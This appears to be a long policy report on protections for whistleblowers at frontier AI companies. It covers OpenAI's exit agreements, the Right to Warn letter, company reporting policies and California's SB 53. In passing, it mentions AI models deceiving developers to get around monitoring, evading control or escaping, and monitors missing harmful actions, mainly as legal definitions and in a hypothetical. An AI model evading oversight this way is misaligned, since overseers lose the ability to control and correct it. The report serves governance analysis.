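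Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, since executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices.

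The documents also showed how OpenAI had applied the terms. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the company gave departing employees seven days to sign. When they asked for another week or two to find a lawyer, it resisted and reminded them that their shares were at stake. After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him it would exclude him from future tender offers. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

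On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and released most former staff from existing ones. CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, said there was an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI made no equally clear promise about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but that statement does not cover someone who refused to sign a document.

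VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo had given up his shares to speak. If OpenAI kept its word, he lost nothing in the end, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign the agreement. The press helped him more than the law did. Vox also had better evidence than the reporters on the Q* story, because former employees had leaked hundreds of pages that established what the agreements said.

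### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, as SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports. The signatories complained that their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

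- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other money already earned;
- to set up a process for reporting risks in which employees can verify that they are anonymous;
- to support open criticism, so that staff can take their concerns about risk to regulators and the public;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

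OpenAI had already met part of the first request. It announced the end of its non-disparagement agreements twelve days before the letter, although Wilson and colleagues credit the letter with that change. The fourth request is the most contentious, because it would sometimes let an employee decide to make the company's secrets public.

The letter described no particular incident, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of it. An outsider could not tell whether the signatories' contracts kept them from giving details or whether they had few to give.

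That June, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up the financial rewards the law offers whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rule 21F-17 forbids companies to obstruct reports to the commission. Senator Chuck Grassley's office made public a follow-up letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair. Grassley told the Associated Press that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August.

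The complaint concerned AI safety but had to rely on a law about investors. According to Wilson and colleagues, it argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public promises on safety. By that logic, a company that had made no such promises would not have broken the law. The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The matter was still unresolved in June 2025.

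### Dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had earlier received a warning for sending board members a memo about the company's weak defences against theft by foreign states. By his account, OpenAI fired him for sharing a document about safety and security with three outside researchers, although he had first removed anything he thought sensitive. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

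In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" in a statement to The Wall Street Journal. The company said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

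Sayidali and colleagues treat Beiermeister's case as part of a pattern, but the public evidence doesn't settle either dispute. Someone who raises a concern may also break a rule, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic can wait until she breaks one. Aschenbrenner's document could have both breached confidentiality and sincerely asked for advice on safety. It would help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who shared similar documents, or how its managers discussed the two critics in private. The company holds nearly all of that evidence, and it may have good reasons not to publish personnel files.

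Milder punishments are even harder to prove. Another employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and thought dismissal less likely. A manager might leave her off an important project or give her a lukewarm review, and have a plausible explanation each time.

Official investigations seldom produce a clear verdict. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), from 2018 to 2023 OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in only 23 to 44 cases a year, while roughly 700 to 870 a year ended in a settlement. GAO does not give the total number of complaints, so these figures don't show how often employees lose. But most employees who obtain some relief do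 so through a settlement, without an official finding that supports their account. Employees also can't complain anonymously, because OSHA has to examine what happened to them at work. Investigations can take years, and one that the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett set off took nearly four.

One specialist told GAO that potential whistleblowers may worry more about being blacklisted from their field than about what their current employer will do. This fear is reasonable in AI because only a few companies train frontier models. But those companies also compete for researchers, and Markov was working at Anthropic when he accused Altman.

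### Outside testers

A company can't threaten an outside tester's job or shares, but it can cut off access to its models. Sayidali and colleagues concede that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to lose access, but they worry that a company could use the same terms against someone who finds something inconvenient. The tester would then face much the same problem as a dismissed employee, since only the company would know the real reason. A testing organisation that depends on invitations might also soften its findings without being threatened, which would be very hard to detect.

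### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. Competitors and foreign intelligence services want their training methods, which can take years to develop, and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each person who learns the details becomes another target, and a journalist or a small non-profit probably has weaker security than a large AI company. Aschenbrenner says he asked OpenAI in his memo to protect its secrets better.

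Teams also need some privacy to think. A researcher who expects to see her messages in a newspaper may stop writing down half-formed worries, including worries about safety. Her colleagues then can't help her work out whether a worry is justified, or act on it if it is.

These arguments support a well-drafted NDA that keeps weights, code, security arrangements and detailed designs from the public, and they justify dismissing someone who gives such material to a competitor. They are weaker for other kinds of information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the much larger body of confidential information. That larger body includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. The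 need for candour is a reason to keep the discussions private, but it is a poor reason to hide the results of a finished safety test.

An NDA that stops employees from speaking to the government is also hard to justify. Wilson and colleagues argue that a whistleblower who needs a trade secret to prove her point can give it to the authorities without showing it to competitors. Government offices can leak or be hacked too, which is a reason for secure channels and careful handling. But requiring her to ask the company's permission first would let the company block a report about itself.

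None of the three arguments supports a lifelong ban on criticism, which covers opinions and public facts. Such a ban protects the company's reputation, and defamation law already deals with damaging falsehoods. The arguments also don't support hiding the ban's existence, or cancelling the vested shares of someone who has revealed nothing. The case for arbitration is stronger, since it can keep technical evidence out of a public courtroom, but a judge can seal that evidence and still publish the outcome.

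Wilson and colleagues suggest that employees could often report a serious risk without revealing the trade secrets behind it. The example researcher could do this only in part, because the danger she has found lies in the design itself. She could say that the model's reasoning had become much harder to read, but an expert would immediately ask why, and she couldn't explain without describing the design.

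## Where can a researcher take a concern, and what happens to it there?

Most whistleblowers tell someone at their own company first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that they had done so in 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the SEC in 2021. AIWI, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, expects the share to be at least as high in AI, because regulators know much less about the technology than the companies. The example researcher would probably start with her manager.

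### Managers, hotlines and boards

A manager can sometimes act on a concern the same day, by ordering another test or raising it with the people who chose the design. But the conversation is not anonymous, and the manager may have helped choose the design or have no authority over it. The concern can also stall without anyone rejecting it, for example if the manager passes on a milder version.

OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first. In its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, it says these channels are often best because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Staff who feel uncomfortable doing that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI opened in April 2024 that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance can send an anonymous reporter questions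 through the line, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, which includes breaches of the law or company policy, differently from "AI Safety Concerns". It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then assigns it to a team without a conflict of interest. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

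OpenAI reviews safety concerns but does not consider these reviews formal investigations. Compliance works with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the right people are already handling the matter as a business or policy decision.

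If the example researcher worked at OpenAI, her report would probably get this kind of review, because she knows of no law or policy that the company has broken. If senior researchers had chosen the design after a full discussion, compliance might find nothing wrong with how they chose it, and training would continue. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a compliance officer usually can't judge whether a design is dangerous, and many of the people who can are building the model. But someone who thinks those people made the wrong decision may be unable to take the concern further. The researcher would have a stronger claim to an investigation if she could show that someone had intentionally broken OpenAI's safety policy, because that counts as misconduct.

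A board has more power than a hotline because it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but it relies on the company's staff for most of its information. Accounts conflict on whether the Q* letter ever reached OpenAI's board, and Aschenbrenner says he received a warning after sending a memo to board members. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises OpenAI for not describing an appeal process or a direct route to the safety committee for people who report a concern and disagree with the outcome.

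### How the companies' policies compare

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says only some employees can use it to report catastrophic risks. Outsiders can read only parts of most companies' whistleblowing policies. Much of what they know about the rest comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on reducing large-scale risks from technology, which sends companies a questionnaire.

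The table draws on the companies' documents, their answers to that questionnaire and AIWI's reading of Anthropic's policy. The scores, out of 10, come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so most of its row relies on what it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

| Company | Published policy | Who is covered | Anonymous reports | Who handles a report | Outside reporting | Score |
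|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework; broader policy is private | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Expressly allowed | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; detailed policies are private | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Yes | Board or audit committee, compliance, legal and HR share oversight | Expressly allowed, according to Google | 5.6 |
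| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Yes | Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns; investigators for misconduct | Authorities and Congress, without notice to the company; media leaks count as misconduct | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct; whistleblower policy is private | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Yes | Under a planned AI protocol, the governance function, chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk | Policy explains outside channels (8 out of 10 for this item) | 4.7 |
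| xAI | None | xAI employees | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | Compliance or legal department | Regulators only | 1.0 |

Anthropic's row reflects AIWI's description of the policy as it stood in December 2025, when Jared Kaplan was the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic (2026) published a revised version in March that adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might break the safety framework. The company told the institute that its private policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules.

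The institute does not rate Microsoft but names it among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. On the criterion of having an executive risk officer, Microsoft got 25% because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. Anthropic got 75%, and the median was zero. Neither finding shows how Microsoft would treat a warning about a dangerous model.

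#### How far to trust the scores

The institute scored each company on 29 items drawn from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions for AI. It grouped the items under five headings, including reporting channels and investigations. It gave 0 where it found no information, so a company can score badly because its policy is weak or secret. Google scored nearly as well as Anthropic, largely because of answers that outsiders cannot check.

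Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the evidence. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. A 10 on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google also got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute in 2025 that it does this. OpenAI received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI read the same policy and found no commitment to a separate process for them. The order of the top three companies therefore means little, though the gap between them and xAI is large.

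The scores are more informative about weaknesses the companies share. No company earned points for watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its system works. Only Google earned any points for letting someone who reports a concern appeal.

A written promise may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless a company explicitly says they do, and that standard American employment contracts leave managers free to dismiss people. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly criticized OpenAI's earlier, three-page policy as too general to offer staff specific guarantees. The 2026 version is 13 pages long. AIWI counts significant or partial progress on 8 of the 13 recommendations it made, and considers the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company.

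#### What staff think

There is little public evidence on whether employees trust these channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. It doesn't report how many people responded or how it found them, so its claim can't show how widespread the distrust is. People who already have a grievance may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. The anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues is also inconclusive.

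As a better test, the Future of Life Institute wants each company to run an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies it rates includes no such survey. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews of its reporting system, but AIWI had no details of what they would measure.

### Lawyers and support organisations

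AIWI recommends that anyone with a serious concern see an independent lawyer before reporting it, even internally. The company's own lawyers are no substitute, because they have to act in the company's interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, goes further and generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles the reports.

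An independent lawyer must keep a client's information confidential. The lawyer can read the client's NDA and equity agreements, work out which laws apply, and help the client document the problem without breaking the law. The client should ask whether sharing company documents is allowed before handing any over. However, a lawyer can't stop a training run and probably can't judge whether a model's design is dangerous.

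*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists several services that AIWI offers. Koch founded AIWI, so this is the organisation's own description. Its Contact Hub puts people in touch with lawyers and non-profits, some of which charge nothing, and AIWI also offers grants towards the cost of a defence. Other groups do related work, including Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. One of Psst.org's founders helped AIWI review OpenAI's 2024 policy.

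AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure whether their concern is justified. The insider stays anonymous and asks independent technical experts a question through a secure platform. She and AIWI choose the experts together, and she is supposed to word the question so that it reveals nothing confidential.

The example researcher might ask how well existing monitoring would work on a model that did ten times as much calculation between readable words, a question researchers already discuss in public. An expert could tell her whether the risk was well known or she had misunderstood it, which might save her from raising a false alarm.

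The expert could not confirm that her company's model posed such a risk without knowing much more about it. Even if she words her question carefully, an expert who follows the field might guess where she works, because few companies train frontier models. The service is most useful for helping her decide whether to report, and its answer would not be evidence about the model.

### Members and committees of Congress

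A member of Congress can take an interest in a dangerous technology without evidence of a crime. The member can write to the company, question its executives at a hearing or propose a law. A committee can also issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. Neither a member nor a committee can order a company to stop training a model.

OpenAI names Congress among the outside authorities that its employees may approach without telling the company. A member's staff are likely to read the report first, and the secrecy of the reporter's identity depends heavily on how carefully they handle it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the law guarantee a confidential and anonymous route to members. They also want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical experts available. Congressional offices need similar expertise, because a staff member who can't tell an alarming design from a routine one may put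 the report aside.

The complaint about OpenAI's contracts shows that congressional attention can help get results. In October 2024, about two months after Senator Grassley wrote to Altman, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Publicity and political pressure probably moved OpenAI faster than the SEC did, but the senator's influence can't be separated from that of the press. The whistleblowers' complaint was also unusually clear, because anyone could read a contract and see whether it stopped people from talking to the government. A senator's office would find it much harder to assess a claim about a model's internal calculations.

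### Journalists and the public

Journalists can promise a source anonymity, compare her account with documents and other people's accounts, and ask the company to respond, but they cannot force it to answer. In July 2025, people at xAI gave Business Insider internal documents about Project Skippy, in which the company had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had still not responded publicly by late 2025.

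Platformer describes another way a story can fail to change much. Executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, and some of its members speak to a reporter or sign an open letter. The company then breaks up the team and announces that safety is everyone's responsibility. This is one journalist's account of a pattern across several companies, and it doesn't mean that every reorganisation is a punishment. Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements led to a much better result, partly because the company could change the terms quickly.

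The companies' positions on talking to the press are less clear than those on talking to regulators. OpenAI told the institute that it fully protects staff who go to outside parties when internal channels fail. The institute's question had given journalists as an example, but OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies, and its policy treats media leaks as misconduct. For protecting responsible disclosure to the media, the institute gave Google 10 out of 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI 0. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI recognises that the law there may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States.

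Someone who speaks publicly under her own name gives up anonymity and control over how people use the information. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement to obtain an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's score of 4.7 reflects its policies, which the institute says Meta undermines by enforcing this agreement.

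Going public can work where internal reporting has failed, but the company can still punish the person who complained, as a case unrelated to AI shows. After Alibaba ignored her internal complaints, an employee posted on the company's intranet in August 2021 that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. The post spread across Chinese social media, and Alibaba fired the manager. That November it also fired her, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation.

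### Why the order matters

Reporting internally first gives the company a chance to fix a problem before anyone gets hurt. Colleagues may also know something the reporter doesn't, such as a safeguard another team is building. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to employers, recommends explaining such context to the person who raised the concern. It also warns that slow responses make people more likely to take their concerns outside the company. If the company does nothing, a written internal report can later help prove that its managers knew about the danger.

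The main disadvantage is that the company may learn who is worried. Anonymity offers limited help if only a few people know about a design, because a detailed report could have come from only one or two of them. The example researcher could leave out details to protect herself, but Compliance might then have too little to act on. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

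Figures on retaliation are weak evidence that going outside is safer than reporting internally. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start inside, so internal reporters would make up most of the retaliation cases even if every route were equally risky. The figure is higher than the 75% of successful cases that began internally, which may reflect some extra risk, but the two percentages describe different groups of people. An employer also finds it easier to punish someone whose identity it knows.

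An internal report can also put evidence at risk. Someone who learns of it could delete messages or stop writing things down, and the company could cut off the whistleblower's access to its systems. Debevoise advises employers to consider consulting a lawyer before cutting off access. It adds that hiring outside lawyers may help a company keep an investigation legally privileged, so it might not have to reveal the contents in court. AIWI sees this as a danger to whistleblowers, who may need the same material to prove retaliation.

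The example researcher can't safely copy everything before she speaks up. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its computer systems as theft, unless the law protects doing so. If she worked there, copies on her own laptop could give the company a reason to dismiss her that had nothing to do with her warning.

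## What does American law protect today?

American law best protects an employee of an AI company when she reports to a manager or a government agency that her employer has broken a law. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, her rights depend on the state where she works and, in California, on her job. None of the laws below clearly protects a private-sector employee who goes to a journalist.

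### Federal law

Congress has passed no general whistleblower law for private companies. It has instead written separate laws for particular industries and subjects, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. For example, these laws protect railway and food-processing workers who report breaches of federal safety rules. No equivalent law covers AI, though the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would.

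The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, so it could protect an official who examines an unreleased model under the voluntary access framework but would not protect the engineer who built the model.

#### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, certain other federal frauds or a violation of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An agreement made before the dispute arose cannot force them to take a retaliation claim under the Act to private arbitration.

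More AI companies came under this law in 2026 by going public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did so in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Meta and Google's parent company have been publicly traded for years. OpenAI has postponed its listing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). An Anthropic employee who reports shareholder fraud to her manager therefore gained a federal right in November that an OpenAI employee still lacks.

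The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only employees who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated. Most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, and the act doesn't protect them if the company fires them before they go to the SEC.

The SEC can also pay for information. According to Debevoise, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC awarded $60 million in its 2025 fiscal year, far less than in previous years.

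Both Acts concern fraud and breaches of securities rules, so a company that builds a dangerous model and describes the danger honestly to investors may not have violated either. In November 2026 four organisations sued five AI developers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, in its share registration documents, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That warning makes it harder for an employee to argue that the company hid the risk. She would have a much stronger claim if her company had told investors that people could read its models' reasoning while it was training a model whose reasoning they couldn't read.

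The OpenAI whistleblowers relied in 2024 on SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies to private companies as well as listed ones. It forbids even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC. The rule doesn't help someone who wants to warn a different agency about a dangerous model. Debevoise reports that the SEC has been giving less priority to enforcing the rule.

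#### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The design of an unreleased model would often qualify. An employee who wrongfully reveals it can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges.

Since 2016 a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given employees immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI).

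The example researcher doesn't meet that condition, because she suspects a danger but knows of no violation. She could not safely rely on this immunity if she described the design to a state attorney general. Even for someone who qualifies, the provision is only a defence against liability for disclosing the secret, and it does not prohibit an employer from dismissing her.

### California's SB 53

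Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or use a contract or policy to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk;
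- the company has broken the Act's own rules on transparency and safety.

A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The danger can come from developing, storing, using or releasing a model, so an employee can report it before the model is released.

#### How catastrophic the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

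- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

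An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute criticised that draft because a model could give terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives and so help them kill hundreds of people without using any of the listed weapons. Legislators lowered the threshold but did not add conventional explosives to the list.

The example researcher would probably rely on the third item, a model that evades control. She could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that models can escape. She would still have to explain how an escape by this model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, and how the new design makes that more likely.

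An architecture diagram alone would not show this. Test results in which monitors missed harmful actions would help, as would a plan to give the model wide internet access. She doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen. But experts disagreed about how much Astra's design mattered, and a company could argue that her worry was part of that general debate and not specific enough.

#### Who counts as a covered employee

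SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain thefts of a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

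The definition probably covers a researcher who builds monitors for chains of thought, but not an engineer who makes training run faster, even if she is the first to understand what a new design does. Product managers, recruiters and data-centre technicians would usually fall outside it too. Contractors and outside evaluators are excluded because they are not employees, and it is unclear whether the law protects someone who gives a warning after leaving her job.

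An earlier draft of the bill, described by the Institute for Law & AI, would have protected employees and contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

A narrow definition of who is protected is defensible because people who assess risks for a living are more likely to recognise a serious one, and a smaller group will disclose fewer trade secrets by mistake. But the company decides what each employee is responsible for. It can keep its risk team away from a sensitive project, or break up a safety team and give its members other work. Those members might then lose protection for later warnings, even though they still know as much about the danger.

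#### Whom she can tell

A covered employee can make a protected report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

The Act also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, but the whistleblower section does not name the office as a recipient. An employee might not realize this, and her warning would have firmer protection if she sent it to the Attorney General.

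The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain a covered employee's report. The Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency after seriously considering trade secrets and security. The Act does not require his office to investigate the report or tell the employee what happened to it.

#### The internal channel

Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel. The standard for using it is slightly easier to meet, because the employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates the danger or violation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken in response.

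At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report. If a covered employee used this channel for a warning like the reported Q* letter, the company would have to show it to the board, though the directors could still decide to do nothing.

California's new AI law does not set a standard for the investigation, but a monthly update would be an improvement for safety staff at OpenAI, whose policy does not treat reviews of safety concerns as formal investigations. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counts the secure channel and the duty to display employees' rights at work among the law's strengths.

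#### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues must first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, even if it wasn't the only reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons if she hadn't reported anything.

Under this rule in SB 53, a company in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's has to produce evidence of how it treated other employees who shared similar documents, or risk losing. The employee must still first show that the whistleblowing contributed to the company's action, which can be difficult if the manager never put the real reason in writing.

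A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether leaving the punishment in place would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees, which reduces one of the deterrents that specialists described to GAO.

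The section sets no amount of damages and, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no rewards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as breaking a published safety framework or hiding an incident, but not for retaliation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The Act doesn't mention arbitration, so a company may still try to use an arbitration clause to keep a dispute out of court.

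### California's general whistleblower law

Most employees of frontier developers will depend on an older statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It covers employees in any job, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of a local, state or federal law or rule. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

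SB 53 has made this older law more useful. Large frontier developers must now publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that any California-based employee who reports a breach of these duties is protected under section 1102.5.

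A large developer now breaks the law if it releases a model without following its published framework, as in Bommasani and colleagues' example. A software engineer who reports this has the same protection as a member of the risk team. But that protection depends on what the company wrote, because employees will have fewer violations to report if the framework is vague or promises little.

Protection against restrictive contracts is weaker. Section 1102.5 forbids company rules and policies that block reports of violations. SB 53 explicitly bans contracts that do so, but only for covered employees. Other staff bound by a broad NDA would have to hope that a court would refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds, which the Institute for Law & AI notes courts sometimes do.

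#### A case against xAI

A lawsuit against xAI may test how far a safety warning counts as a report of a violation. Devin Kim, the engineer in the case, joined the company in 2024 and later led work on tools for post-training, when developers refine a model after its main training. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

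Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that he repeatedly warned executives that releasing the Grok chatbot without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, and could help spread weapons of mass destruction. In mid-September 2025, he was about to present his safety findings to his team when, by his account, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba called him in and dismissed him. Neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX had commented when the article appeared, and no court has tested the claims.

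xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, and his suit relies on California's whistleblower laws. That probably explains why it puts so much weight on illegality. One allegation is that Ba misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit required by European Union rules. This may count for little under section 1102.5, which mentions only local, state and federal law.

SB 53 might not have made his case simpler. His warnings were about safety, but the law defines covered employees by their duties, so a court would first have had to decide whether someone who led work on research tools was responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

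#### Could reckless development itself be illegal?

Two other lawsuits could indirectly widen section 1102.5. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law.

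If dangerous development or testing breaks that law, section 1102.5 should cover an employee who reports it, whatever her job. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, so she doesn't have to wait for a judgment. She could point out that the state's attorney general has made a similar argument in court.

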